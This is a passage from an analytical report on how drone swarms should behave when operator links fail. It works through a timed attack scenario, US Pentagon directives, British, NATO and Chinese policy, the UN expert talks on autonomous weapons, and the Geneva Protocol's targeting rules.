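In a swarm with a leader drone, one link connects the operator to the leader, and others connect the leader to its followers. Verbruggen similarly distinguishes between the swarm's autonomy from its human operator and each drone's autonomy from the swarm.

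If the operator's link fails, the operator can no longer give orders, pass on information or call off the attack, and usually loses the video too. The drones can still coordinate, so the attack may look as orderly as before. If the leader loses contact with a follower, that follower stops receiving tasks. It may attack a vehicle that another drone has already destroyed, or miss a recall that reached the leader. A follower with its own radio link to the operator could still receive the recall.

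A link can also fail in only one direction. A jammer near the drones may drown out the operator's commands while the operator, several kilometres away, still receives the drones' video. The operator could then watch soldiers surrender without being able to stop the strike.

Drones cannot tell a failed link from a silent operator unless the operator sends a regular signal. If that signal goes out once a minute, as often as Swarmer's operators can transmit, the drones need at least a minute to detect a failure. More frequent signals would reveal a failure sooner but would give the enemy more transmissions to locate and jam.

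### What jamming has changed in Ukraine

CSIS's 2026 report *Defining Autonomy* calls the continuous link to an operator the critical weakness of today's unmanned systems. When jamming, terrain or distance cuts the link, most of them crash or drift off course. A typical strike by one small piloted drone takes three to six people, and drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine. Jamming therefore deprives an armed force of much of its firepower, which is a strong reason to move more of the work on board. The Lieber Institute piece reports that Ukrainian and Russian drones are taking over more of the targeting and final steering as electronic warfare cuts their links.

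Jamming has clearly shifted control of the last part of many attacks from the pilot to software on the drone, but it is much less certain how often it has also shifted the choice of target. In many designs, the pilot picks a vehicle and the software keeps the drone on course after the video breaks up, so a human has still selected the target. CSIS calls automatic target recognition and navigation assistance routine in Ukraine, but finds that nobody has fielded a drone that can handle a whole attack by itself. It names Russia's V2U as the closest. Later in the same analysis, however, it says Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems", which is hard to reconcile with that finding.

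The technical step from tracking one target to finding another may be small. Software that can keep a drone locked on a tank has to recognise the tank in the image, and similar software could look for another tank after the link fails. The lost-link rule determines whether the drone may attack what it finds.

### Four rules for a lost link

Designers can choose among four basic rules.

| Rule | The human decision behind it | Military cost |
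|---|---|---|
| Return | A commander decided before launch that there would be no attack without contact | An enemy with a good jammer can send the whole swarm home |
| Wait | A person must confirm the authorisation again before any strike | The drones use up their batteries under fire while targets escape |
| Strike approved targets only | A person chose each target before the link failed | The swarm must ignore new targets, and drones whose targets have left are wasted |
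| Keep selecting | A commander set the mission limits and authorised force against anything that fits them | The commander cannot redirect the swarm or warn it about friendly troops |

A swarm can combine the rules. It might wait for five minutes and then return, since its batteries limit how long it can wait. It can also apply different rules to different links. A leader that loses contact with the operator might continue with approved targets, while a follower that loses contact with the leader returns home.

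The rule also has to cover a drone that is already diving at its target when the signal stops. Breaking off two seconds before impact could send the warhead into a nearby house, so a designer might let the drone finish its attack after a certain point. The operator would then be unable to stop the strike in the last moments before impact.

The Lieber Institute piece stresses that engineers fix the point of human decision when they design the swarm, and that a commander cannot find a human decision afterwards if the design never required one. A commander who does not know which lost-link rule the software will follow therefore does not know what they are authorising. If commanders could choose the rule before each mission, they could have a swarm return home if it lost contact over a town but continue if it did so over open sea.

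### One attack under all four rules

At 10:00 an operator authorises up to six strikes on armoured vehicles in a two-kilometre square over the next 30 minutes. The swarm has twelve drones, including the leader, and each can make one strike. The leader flies ahead and reports five vehicles, A to E. The operator examines the video and marks A, B and C for attack. No drone can reach the vehicles before 10:13.

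The operator's link fails in both directions at 10:04. At 10:07 the crews of B and D surrender to soldiers on the operator's side. The enemy shoots down the leader at 10:09, and another drone takes over. At 10:12 the remaining eleven drones split into groups of six and five, each with its own leader, that cannot communicate with each other.

| Time | Return | Wait | Approved targets only | Keep selecting |
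|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:04 | All drones turn back | All drones circle | Drones continue towards A, B and C | Drones continue towards all five vehicles and look for more |
| 10:07 | The swarm threatens neither crew | Neither crew is in danger unless the operator regains contact and releases the swarm | The crew of B is in danger | The crews of B and D are in danger |
| 10:09 | The drones keep flying home | The drones keep waiting if the new leader has the instruction to wait | The attack continues if the new leader has the list of targets | The attack continues, but the new leader identifies the vehicles |
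| 10:12 | Two groups fly home | The operator may regain contact with only one group | Both groups may attack the same three vehicles | Each group selects targets and counts its strikes separately |

At 10:04 every drone is still acting on a human decision. Under the return and wait rules, that decision is not to use force without contact. If the swarm may strike only approved targets, the operator's choice of A, B and C still governs the attack. Without that choice the swarm would have nothing to strike, because the 10:00 order named a kind of target but no particular vehicle. If the swarm keeps selecting targets, it relies on the 10:00 order alone, and the operator's closer look at three of the vehicles no longer affects what it strikes.

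When the crews surrender at 10:07, the drones' instructions do not change. The soldiers who accept the surrender may tell the commander by another radio within a minute. The commander then knows about the surrender and has the authority to spare the crews, but cannot reach the swarm. The drones' cameras might record raised hands or a white flag, but this helps only if the software can recognise a surrender and has instructions to hold fire. If the soldiers climb into the captured vehicles, a swarm that is still selecting targets may attack its own side.

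The operator could make a similar mistake under the wait rule. Suppose the link returns at 10:20 and the screen still shows three marked vehicles. An operator who immediately tells the swarm to continue would send a drone to B. Verbruggen warns that people who suddenly have to take over a system make rushed decisions and errors when they lack time to assess its state. A reconnected swarm should therefore not treat old marks as fresh approvals.

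When the leader changes at 10:09, what the new leader can do depends on where the swarm stored the human's decisions. If only the lost drone had the list of approved vehicles, its successor has no human choice to act on and should wait or return. Treating every armoured vehicle as approved because the 10:00 order mentions armoured vehicles would be a serious error. If the swarm keeps selecting targets itself, the successor needs only the mission limits, but it may mistake a tracked farm machine for a sixth vehicle. No person has approved the new leader or seen what its camera shows, though it might be better placed to receive the operator's signal.

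After the split at 10:12, the limit of six strikes may no longer hold. If each group counts only its own strikes, the larger group can make six and the smaller one five, for a total of eleven. Neither group can tell whether the missing drones have crashed or are attacking on their own, and the operator doesn't know that there are two groups. Designers could prevent the extra strikes by giving six of the twelve drones permission for one strike each before launch and having the other six only search. But after a split, the drones with permission might be in the wrong group, or they might be lost and their permissions with them.

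The square can become unreliable if jamming also blocks satellite navigation. If each drone's position error grows by 20 metres a minute from 10:04, it will reach 520 metres by 10:30. A drone could then attack a vehicle well outside the boundary because its software wrongly placed the vehicle inside. A time limit is more reliable because each drone can carry its own clock.

### Authorisation that expires

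The 10:00 order expires at 10:30 whether or not the link works. A designer can add a shorter limit that starts from the last contact with the operator. A three-minute limit would end the authorisation at 10:07, before any drone can reach a vehicle. A ten-minute limit would end it at 10:14, which leaves enough time for a drone to hit B.

The objection to authorisations that lapse unless renewed is that an enemy could disarm the swarm by jamming it for long enough. Suppose the operator sends a renewal every minute and jamming blocks half of them at random. A three-minute authorisation lapses if the next three renewals all fail, which happens after one in eight successful renewals. A five-minute authorisation lapses after one in 32. Commanders will therefore want longer periods, but a 30-minute period would restrict the swarm no more than the limit already in the order.

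Renewals also need to come from a person. If the operator's software sends them automatically, they show that the radio works but not that anyone still wants the attack to continue. If a person must press a button every minute, they may start pressing it without thinking.

### A minimum number of drones in contact

A swarm can also require a minimum number of drones to be in contact with one another before any of them uses force. With a minimum of seven out of the original twelve, neither group could strike after the split into six and five. If the split had been seven and four, only the larger group could have continued. Two groups can never both have seven of the twelve drones, so this rule prevents two leaders from running separate attacks under one order. The minimum must be based on the original number, because if each group counted only the drones it could still reach, both would conclude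 that none were missing.

The military objection is that the swarm can no longer strike after heavy losses, which may be when the troops it supports need it most. Once the enemy has shot down six of the twelve drones, the other six cannot attack. A lower minimum, such as four, would let them attack, but it would also let both halves of a split swarm attack.

Contact among the drones also doesn't replace contact with a person. All seven could be following a mistaken leader, and the Lieber Institute piece warns that if an enemy misleads the leader, every follower inherits the error. It also describes a small-group design in which the drones engage only when each member's targeting threshold is met. That would make it harder for one misled drone to start an attack, though it wouldn't help if all of them had the same blind spot. Neither design would have given the drones the information that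 the crews of B and D had surrendered.

### A bar on widening the limits

Designers can prevent a new leader from expanding the area, time, kinds of target or amount of force that a human approved. The leader could still narrow these limits, for example by no longer targeting a vehicle that has moved next to a school. To enforce this, every drone would carry a copy of the limits and reject any task outside them. A follower that receives only coordinates could check the area and the time, but not whether the object there is an armoured vehicle.

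This prohibition can block legitimate changes. Suppose the commander extends the square by 500 metres at 10:03, and only the first leader receives the message. Its successor will not attack in the added area, even though a human has authorised it. Armed forces could accept this limitation, or have the first leader copy each new order to all its followers with a digital signature that proves who sent it.

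Restrictions need the opposite treatment. Suppose the operator orders the swarm at 10:03 to spare vehicle C, and only some drones receive the message. The safest rule is for the others to adopt the restriction as soon as it reaches them, without waiting for the operator to confirm it. An enemy might exploit this rule by sending false restrictions, so restrictions would need signatures too.

A more basic objection is that the bar fixes the wording of an order but not how software applies it. Two leader drones may both have permission to attack "armoured vehicles" but differ in whether they classify an armoured ambulance as one. The second leader can then attack an ambulance that the first would not have attacked, without changing the limits.

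### The lost-communications clause in US policy

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), known as Directive 3000.09, limited what semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms could do when communications degraded or failed. They were not to select and engage targets "that have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator". Under this clause, a drone could still return, wait or attack an approved target.

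A weapon that did not comply with the clause could still go ahead if three senior officials approved it before formal development and again before fielding. Weapons designed to be autonomous from the start generally needed the same approvals. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* stresses that the directive neither prohibited autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop.

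The clause does not appear in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 text. A different provision now covers part of what it covered. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from the senior review only if its makers do not intend it to function autonomously in any mode. Scharre's *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) explains that any weapon with an autonomous mode must therefore go through the review, apart from the listed exemptions. Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive and annotated the main changes in the new one, but he did not comment on the missing clause.

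A drone that starts choosing its own targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode, so it would normally need senior approval under either text. The new version also makes it harder to claim that a human had already selected the targets, because it defines a "specific target group" as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks, and excludes a general class or type. The operator's 10:00 order for "armoured vehicles" in a square would not meet that definition, but the marks on A, B and C would.

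The 2023 text still lacks the 2012 clause's explicit limit on what a semi-autonomous drone may do without a link. Its rules depend instead on what designers intend the drone to do. If a software fault makes a drone select a new target after it loses its link, the drone has no intended autonomous mode, so only the general rules on failures apply. Those rules list jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure and require the Pentagon to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", but they do not prescribe what the drone must do when the signal stops.

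A weapon must end an engagement or ask the operator if it cannot finish within the commander's intended limits, which since 2023 have covered geographic area as well as time. At 10:04 the swarm is inside its square and has 26 minutes left, so losing the link would not by itself trigger this rule.

Another change in 2023 made some supervised weapons more dependent on their communications links. The earlier text exempted certain defensive systems from senior review if they protected bases or vehicles with people present. Scharre points out that those people could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The new text also exempts networked defences whose weapons are elsewhere, and defences for uncrewed vessels and vehicles. A remote operator may be unable to switch off such a weapon once the link has failed. However, the directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one that lets people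 intervene even during a failure, and it counts degraded communications as a cause of failure. A defensive swarm that kept firing when no one could intervene would be hard to fit into that definition.

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the 2023 directive within 90 days and then review it every year. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how he would reduce the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or curtailed human judgment over force. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Gallego was also concerned about harm to American and allied personnel. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* called for tighter definitions. The deadline fell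 on 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it or whether a new text would restore the clause.

### Whether an order still counts when nobody can withdraw it

Those who think an order given beforehand can provide enough human control point out that commanders have long used weapons they cannot recall once fired, such as artillery shells. The Pentagon's directive classes some "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous if their crews use them in a way that makes the seeker likely to find only the selected targets. On this view, the order at 10:00 was complete when the operator gave it, and losing radio contact four minutes later does not undo the judgment behind it. Sending the swarm home might also do more harm if the commander then shells the whole square.

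Their opponents reply that a shell leaves far fewer choices open, because it flies for about a minute and falls near a point that a person chose. The swarm in the example could spend 26 minutes without contact, searching four square kilometres for vehicles that nobody had seen when the order was given. Verbruggen argues that swarms should count as platforms rather than munitions, because they can do far more after launch and their drones respond to one another. She concludes that people need some control after launch. She also notes that operators of drones and aircraft ordinarily check whether the situation has changed before the final engagement, which is impossible when the link is lost.

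The disagreement is partly about words. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) uses "control" to cover "both the mental judgment and the physical act" needed to prevent harm. An order that nobody can withdraw may reflect human judgment, but it leaves no physical means of acting on a change of mind. The US directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Pentagon removed several references to control in 2023, and an official told civil society groups that the word had raised questions about how it differed from judgment. A defender of the American wording can therefore accept that control ended at 10:04 and still maintain that human judgment governs the attack. Human Rights Watch would regard the loss of control as a reason not to allow the attack.

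Other parts of the disagreement can be measured. Suppose that events which should stop a strike, such as a surrender or the arrival of an ambulance, happen in the square at random about once an hour. The chance of at least one within *t* minutes is:

*1 − e^(−t/60)*

That gives about 2.5% for 90 seconds and 35% for 26 minutes. An order that nobody can withdraw is therefore much easier to defend when it covers a short attack on a quiet area. Those who insist that every order be withdrawable have to explain why they accept a shell, which can't be recalled once fired, but not a swarm that has 90 seconds to search one empty field. They can answer that a person chose the shell's target but not the swarm's, but that is an objection to machines selecting targets, and it would still apply if the communications link worked.

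Those who argue that an order given before communications fail is enough by itself must explain why it would not also cover a swarm that waits for a week, which would begin to resemble a minefield. A strict time limit would distinguish the two cases, but somebody has to set it. Scharre reads the 2023 directive as ruling out autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography, but the directive gives no maximum duration or area.

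## What official policies and the UN talks require of humans

Most official rules on autonomous weapons would let a commander give one order to a whole swarm, as long as they set limits and remain answerable for the attack. The rules differ on when a swarm counts as autonomous, who must review it before use, and whether someone must be able to stop it. Governments wrote most of these rules with a single weapon in mind, so applying them to a leader drone and its followers takes some interpretation.

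### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Under Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the US mission to the UN explained in 2016 that the omission was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances.

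This flexibility partly suits swarms, since a commander could approve a broad order over open sea but insist on approving each target in a town. However, it gives an investigator little to measure. A commander who spent an hour studying the area and one who accepted the software's default settings could both claim to have exercised appropriate judgment.

The directive is more specific about the operator's controls. They must make clear which actions the operator needs to take and which the system will take, give feedback on the system's status, and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A display that showed only "swarm attacking" would probably not meet these requirements, because the operator could not tell whether the leader drone was assigning drones to approved targets or choosing new ones.

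### Is the weapon the drone or the swarm?

The directive classifies a weapon mainly by who selects its targets, and it defines an operator as a person. A leader drone therefore cannot count as the operator of its followers.

Suppose an unarmed leader drone finds vehicles and sends their coordinates to armed followers, which attack without anyone's approval. If each drone is a separate weapon system, a maker could argue that neither the leader nor the followers need senior approval, although together they carry out an attack in which no human chose the target. A follower is not semi-autonomous, because no person selected its target. It isn't clearly autonomous either, because an autonomous weapon must be able to "select and engage targets", and the follower only engages them. The leader does select targets, but the directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms.

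Treating the whole swarm as the weapon system closes this gap. The directive uses the Pentagon military dictionary's definition of "weapon system", which covers one or more weapons together with the equipment and means of delivery they need. The followers cannot find a target without the leader, so the leader is part of that equipment. The swarm as a whole selects and engages targets, which makes it autonomous. This is the better reading because the directive is meant to prevent unintended engagements, and many of them would begin with the choice of target. But the directive never mentions swarms, and a company that wanted to avoid the review would have a reason to count the drones separately.

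If the swarm is the weapon system, whether it is classified as semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on what the operator has selected. A semi-autonomous weapon may prioritize targets the operator has selected and choose when to fire, so a leader drone can do both without making the swarm autonomous.

| What people decide | What the leader drone decides | Likely classification of the swarm |
|---|---|---|
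| Three named radar stations | Which drone attacks which station | Semi-autonomous |
| Five named stations, with enough drones for three | Which three to attack | Semi-autonomous, because it only ranks selected targets |
| A particular column of tanks | Which tanks to attack first | Semi-autonomous while the column is identifiable |
| The same column, which has since scattered | Which tanks in the area belonged to it | Unclear |
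| Any armoured vehicle in an area | Which vehicles to attack | Autonomous |
| Any drone attacking a base, with an operator who can stop the defence | Which drones to intercept | Autonomous, but normally exempt from senior review |

Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm against a formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks disperse before the drones arrive. Just Security considers it uncertain whether the swarm may then search for the individual tanks, and says that doing so would arguably break the link to the original human judgment.

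At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank could travel 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so tanks that could have gone in any direction might be anywhere in about 314 square kilometres. A swarm that attacked every tank it found there would in practice be following an order to attack a type of target, which the directive does not accept as a "specific target group". The case that the swarm was attacking the same group would be much stronger if its drones had kept each tank in view since the operator selected it. If they had lost sight of the tanks, the operator could look at the new images and select again.

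### A swarm that could select targets but isn't meant to

The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon by what its makers intend it to engage, so a weapon is not necessarily autonomous just because its software could select targets. Just Security gives the example of the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can use its Lattice software to recognise and track targets and hunt as a swarm. Anduril has marketed the drones as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must still decide whether to attack each potential target. The drones are therefore reportedly used as semi-autonomous weapons, although they could operate autonomously.

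This lets armed forces use capable software while a person still chooses the target. But the human decision may then depend on a setting or a standing order, which is easier to change than an aircraft. The directive addresses this by requiring combatant commanders to get specific approval before using or modifying an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside its exemption. Enforcing that rule would require knowing when a unit changed the setting, which would be much easier if the swarm recorded every change and who made it.

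### What the senior review covers

An autonomous swarm for attacking ground vehicles would need approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it the first time, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment the second.

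Before development, these officials must verify that the system's way of selecting and engaging targets accounts for risks to "non-targets". In a swarm, this review should cover the leader's scoring formula, and the reviewers could reject one that ignores bystanders. Before fielding, the officials must verify that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy action, and have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

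Testing must include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour the designers did not foresee. This is probably the requirement most directly relevant to swarms, because tests of single drones do not show how the group will behave.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures change so much that they fall outside the approval. That list doesn't include the number of drones, so a company could argue that an approval for a swarm of ten also covers a hundred drones running the same software on the same mission. But tests of ten drones cover only a tiny fraction of the situations that a hundred can get into. Reviewers could prevent this argument by stating a maximum swarm size in the approval.

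The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the review, along with some supervised defences against attacks by objects such as missiles and drones, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for any autonomous weapon. The directive doesn't say how long a waiver may last.

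Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding, so the Swarm Forge trial in June 2026 would not have needed the second approval. Giving the same drones to a combat unit for operational use would count as fielding, even if the Pentagon still called them prototypes. According to Just Security, there were no known reports as of July 2026 that the United States had deployed a fully autonomous weapon for offensive use.

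### Which drone must stop, and whom it must ask

The directive requires a weapon to stop or request the operator's input when it cannot keep within its limits. Those limits cover time, area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", which could include a maximum of six strikes.

If a follower drone drifts outside its area, the leader drone's approval to continue does not satisfy the rule, because the leader is not a person. The follower must contact the operator, perhaps through the leader, or break off.

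The rule is less clear about how much of the swarm has to stop. If one drone out of twelve cannot stay within the area, it would be excessive to recall the other eleven. But if the swarm no longer has a reliable count of its strikes, no drone can determine whether the next one is permitted, so all of them should stop or refer the decision to a human operator. Designers would need to decide in advance which limits apply to each drone and which to the group.

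### Proposed changes to the US rules

The June 2026 presidential memorandum NSPM-11 ordered an update of the directive, but it is mainly about adopting AI faster. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) describes it as an instruction to the armed forces and national security agencies to do so. The status of the update is unclear, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to the rules for swarms.

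Congress may write some of those rules into law. On 10 June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, which would make the directive's review process a legal requirement. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would also require weapons to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or terminate, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

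For a swarm, the records could matter most because they might show whether a person or the recognition software put an object on the task list, and whether the drones' bids changed which object they struck. But a record stored only on the leader would be lost if the enemy shot the leader down, so the drones would need to send copies to each other or to the operator.

The draft would also require fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, which are harder to apply to a swarm because one person cannot fly forty drones by hand if the software fails. The requirement would be practical if it meant that the operator could take over the leader or order every drone to land.

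According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's draft largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology. The draft would have the Pentagon's independent testing office check that such weapons work against a capable enemy, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The draft also proposes a command for robotics and autonomous systems whose duties would include developing doctrine. This would settle one of the questions left open by the Pentagon's own plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

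A committee's draft becomes law only if both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it. It is unclear whether these provisions have become law.

### British, NATO and Chinese policies

Britain's policy comes closest to explicitly accepting an order to the whole swarm. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry accepts that people could provide this by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting limits on it beforehand. A commander who fixed the area, time and kinds of target could therefore comply without approving each target, if that was appropriate in the circumstances.

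NATO's 2021 AI strategy is more general. Its principle of "governability" calls for appropriate interaction between people and machines, and for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. This would favour a swarm that an operator can recall, but it doesn't determine who should select targets. Allies that combine their drones in one swarm would still have to agree on that.

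China has put more weight on whether people can stop a weapon. In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as having five characteristics: they are lethal, operate without human intervention or control for the whole task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that expand their abilities beyond human expectations. Acceptable weapons could be highly autonomous as long as people could suspend them at any time.

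If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable, the ban would cover very little. A swarm that selected its own targets would not be banned if it had a working recall command or was not indiscriminate. The standard for acceptable weapons is much stricter. A swarm that kept attacking after jamming cut its link would fail it, because nobody could suspend the attack. Many swarms would therefore fit neither of the proposal's categories.

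The United States and China have also discussed human control directly. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. China referred more broadly to keeping AI "always under human control". Even if both governments accept Bessent's version, "involved" could mean that a person approves each target or only that a person launches the swarm.

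### How the UN text defines an autonomous weapon

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2019 its members endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons, confirming that humanitarian law applies to such weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot pass to machines. The principles allow people and machines to interact in various ways at different stages of a weapon's life, so they don't settle whether a person must approve each target.

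A group of government experts then spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement. Its *Rolling text* of 18 December (GGE on LAWS, 2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of at least one weapon with "technological components". Together they must be capable of identifying a target, selecting it and engaging it with no intervention by a human operator in those tasks.

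The draft doesn't mention swarms, but this wording fits them better than the US directive does. Armed followers are weapons, and an unarmed leader that finds their targets is a technological component. The word "functionally" was a late addition, according to Acheson (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. It helps because drones that fly a kilometre apart can still work as one system, so a maker would find it difficult to argue that the leader and its followers must count separately.

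Under the draft, a weapon can be autonomous even if a person set the parameters of its targets. If a commander ordered a swarm to attack "armoured vehicles in this square" and the leader drone chose the vehicles, the swarm would therefore still fall within the definition.

The experts were still working on the definition in the last hours of their final session in September 2026. In an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explains that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed for. He also explains that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. A category within which the system picks its own targets does not qualify.

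On that reading, a leader drone cannot turn five scattered vehicles into a specific group by labelling them as one. The UN description closely matches the US definition, but the two treat unused abilities differently. A swarm that could select its own targets, but whose operators always select them, could be semi-autonomous under US policy and still fall within the UN description.

An earlier version of the text also covered weapons that needed only "nominal human input" after activation. This would have included weapons whose operators approved strikes without reading the requests. The British advocacy group Article 36 (2024) supported the wording as a way to close loopholes. The December 2025 draft doesn't include it, so a government could more easily argue that such approval counts as human intervention.

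### Limits on the number of engagements

The December draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To provide this, it would have states limit the types of target a weapon can engage when operating autonomously, where and for how long it can do so, and how many engagements it can carry out. States should also operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations.

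None of these measures requires a human decision on every target. The draft mostly regulates the mission limits that a commander sets for the whole swarm, and it would allow both swarm-level and unit-level control.

The limit on engagements matters especially for swarms, because limits on area and time don't restrict how much force many drones can use. A hundred drones that stay inside a permitted valley for ten minutes can still make a hundred strikes. But the draft doesn't define an engagement. If two of the bombers that run Swarmer's software drop 50 bombs on one dugout, a commander could count one engagement for the target, two for the aircraft or 50 for the bombs. A commander who wants to limit the damage would have to specify which the swarm should count, and make sure that the drones keep a common count if they lose contact with one another.

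Another measure would prevent a weapon from "significantly" modifying its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. This would stop a leader drone from adding a second valley to its search area. Whether it would stop the leader from lowering its recognition threshold is less clear, because that broadens an order without changing its wording. If the measure is to protect the commander's decision, such a change should count as significant.

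The draft also says that people should be able to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it should have a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "or", a swarm that could not be recalled after communications failed might still comply by shutting itself down after 30 minutes. That would not protect a crew that surrendered after ten minutes. China's standard for acceptable weapons would be harder to meet, because it requires that people be able to suspend them at any time.

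One of the proposed prohibitions, which could affect leaderless swarms, would bar states from using an autonomous weapon if they could not anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as humanitarian law requires. People can rarely predict exactly how a leaderless swarm will move, but they may still be able to predict its effects. The drones' exact paths may not matter much if they can strike only warships in an otherwise empty stretch of sea, but in a town those paths could determine which street they attack.

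### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The text changed several more times before the experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement from the first days of that session, welcomes a draft that still included limits on the number of engagements. That draft allowed only a human to change the system's target and mission parameters. Human Rights Watch urged states to keep these points and to put the word "human" before both "judgment" and "control".

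States settled on a different word order. In a United Nations transcript, Greece says that it preferred the original wording but could accept "control and human judgment", since the text made clear that humans exercise the control. The difference matters because "control" on its own could include control by software. A leader drone controls its followers in the engineering sense, and a text meant to protect human authority should not allow that to count as the control it requires.

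States agreed on the wording but not on what it requires. Before the adoption, Türkiye stated that it did not read the text as demanding constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use, and that it understood the text to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters a human had authorised. That is close to a defence of swarm-level control. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia called human control important but wanted each state to choose its form. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had been deleted. The earlier drafts are therefore better evidence of what states were discussing than of what they all accepted.

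The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that acts as guardian of humanitarian law, wanted stricter rules in any treaty. It proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A swarm could then not select a civilian lorry as a target even if soldiers were using it. The software would not have to assess how people are using an object, which is difficult, but armed forces would need a human decision, or another weapon, to attack many real military targets. The ICRC also urged states not to weaken or narrow the definition of an autonomous weapon.

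### Two more years of talks

Supporters of a treaty hoped that the convention's Review Conference in November 2026 would start formal negotiations. In *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement or open to negotiating one. But the convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law was enough.

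On 21 November the conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide whether it should be binding only after it is drafted. The Swiss presidency called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both assessments are fair, because the group has its first mandate to write an instrument rather than just elements of one, but any state that dislikes the result can still block a treaty.

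The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can block its resolutions, but those on this subject do not bind governments. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 to hold consultations in New York open to all UN members, including those outside the convention. A year later, it called on the convention's members to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations. Supporters of a treaty could use the Assembly to start talks without consensus, but the states building the most advanced swarms could refuse to join any resulting treaty.

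## Applying the law of targeting to a swarm's choices

A treaty on autonomous weapons is years away at best. Until then, whether a swarm's strikes are lawful depends mainly on Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. The Protocol regulates "attacks" and places duties on the people who plan and decide on them. When one order produces many strikes on targets that a leader drone has chosen, it can be hard to establish what counts as the attack and who decided on it.

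Schmitt's *Conflict in Gregoria and Tanaka* (2024), which grew out of a US Naval War College workshop of military lawyers and academics, reports that 174 states have ratified the Protocol. The United States and Israel have not. But Schmitt notes that many of the Protocol's targeting rules also reflect customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

### The Protocol's rules on attacks

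| Article | Rule | Difficulty with a swarm |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | Attacks are "acts of violence against the adversary", in offence or defence | One order may lead to many acts of violence |
| 50 and 52(3) | In case of doubt, attackers must treat a person as a civilian, and must presume that a normally civilian object has no military use | Software turns doubt into a number |
| 51(4) | Attackers must direct an attack at a specific military objective and be able to limit its effects | The order may name only a kind of target |
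| 51(5) | An attack must not cause civilian harm that planners can expect to be excessive, or treat separate targets in a town as one | The harm comes from many strikes in different places |
| 52(2) | An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite advantage at the time | The advantage may disappear after launch |
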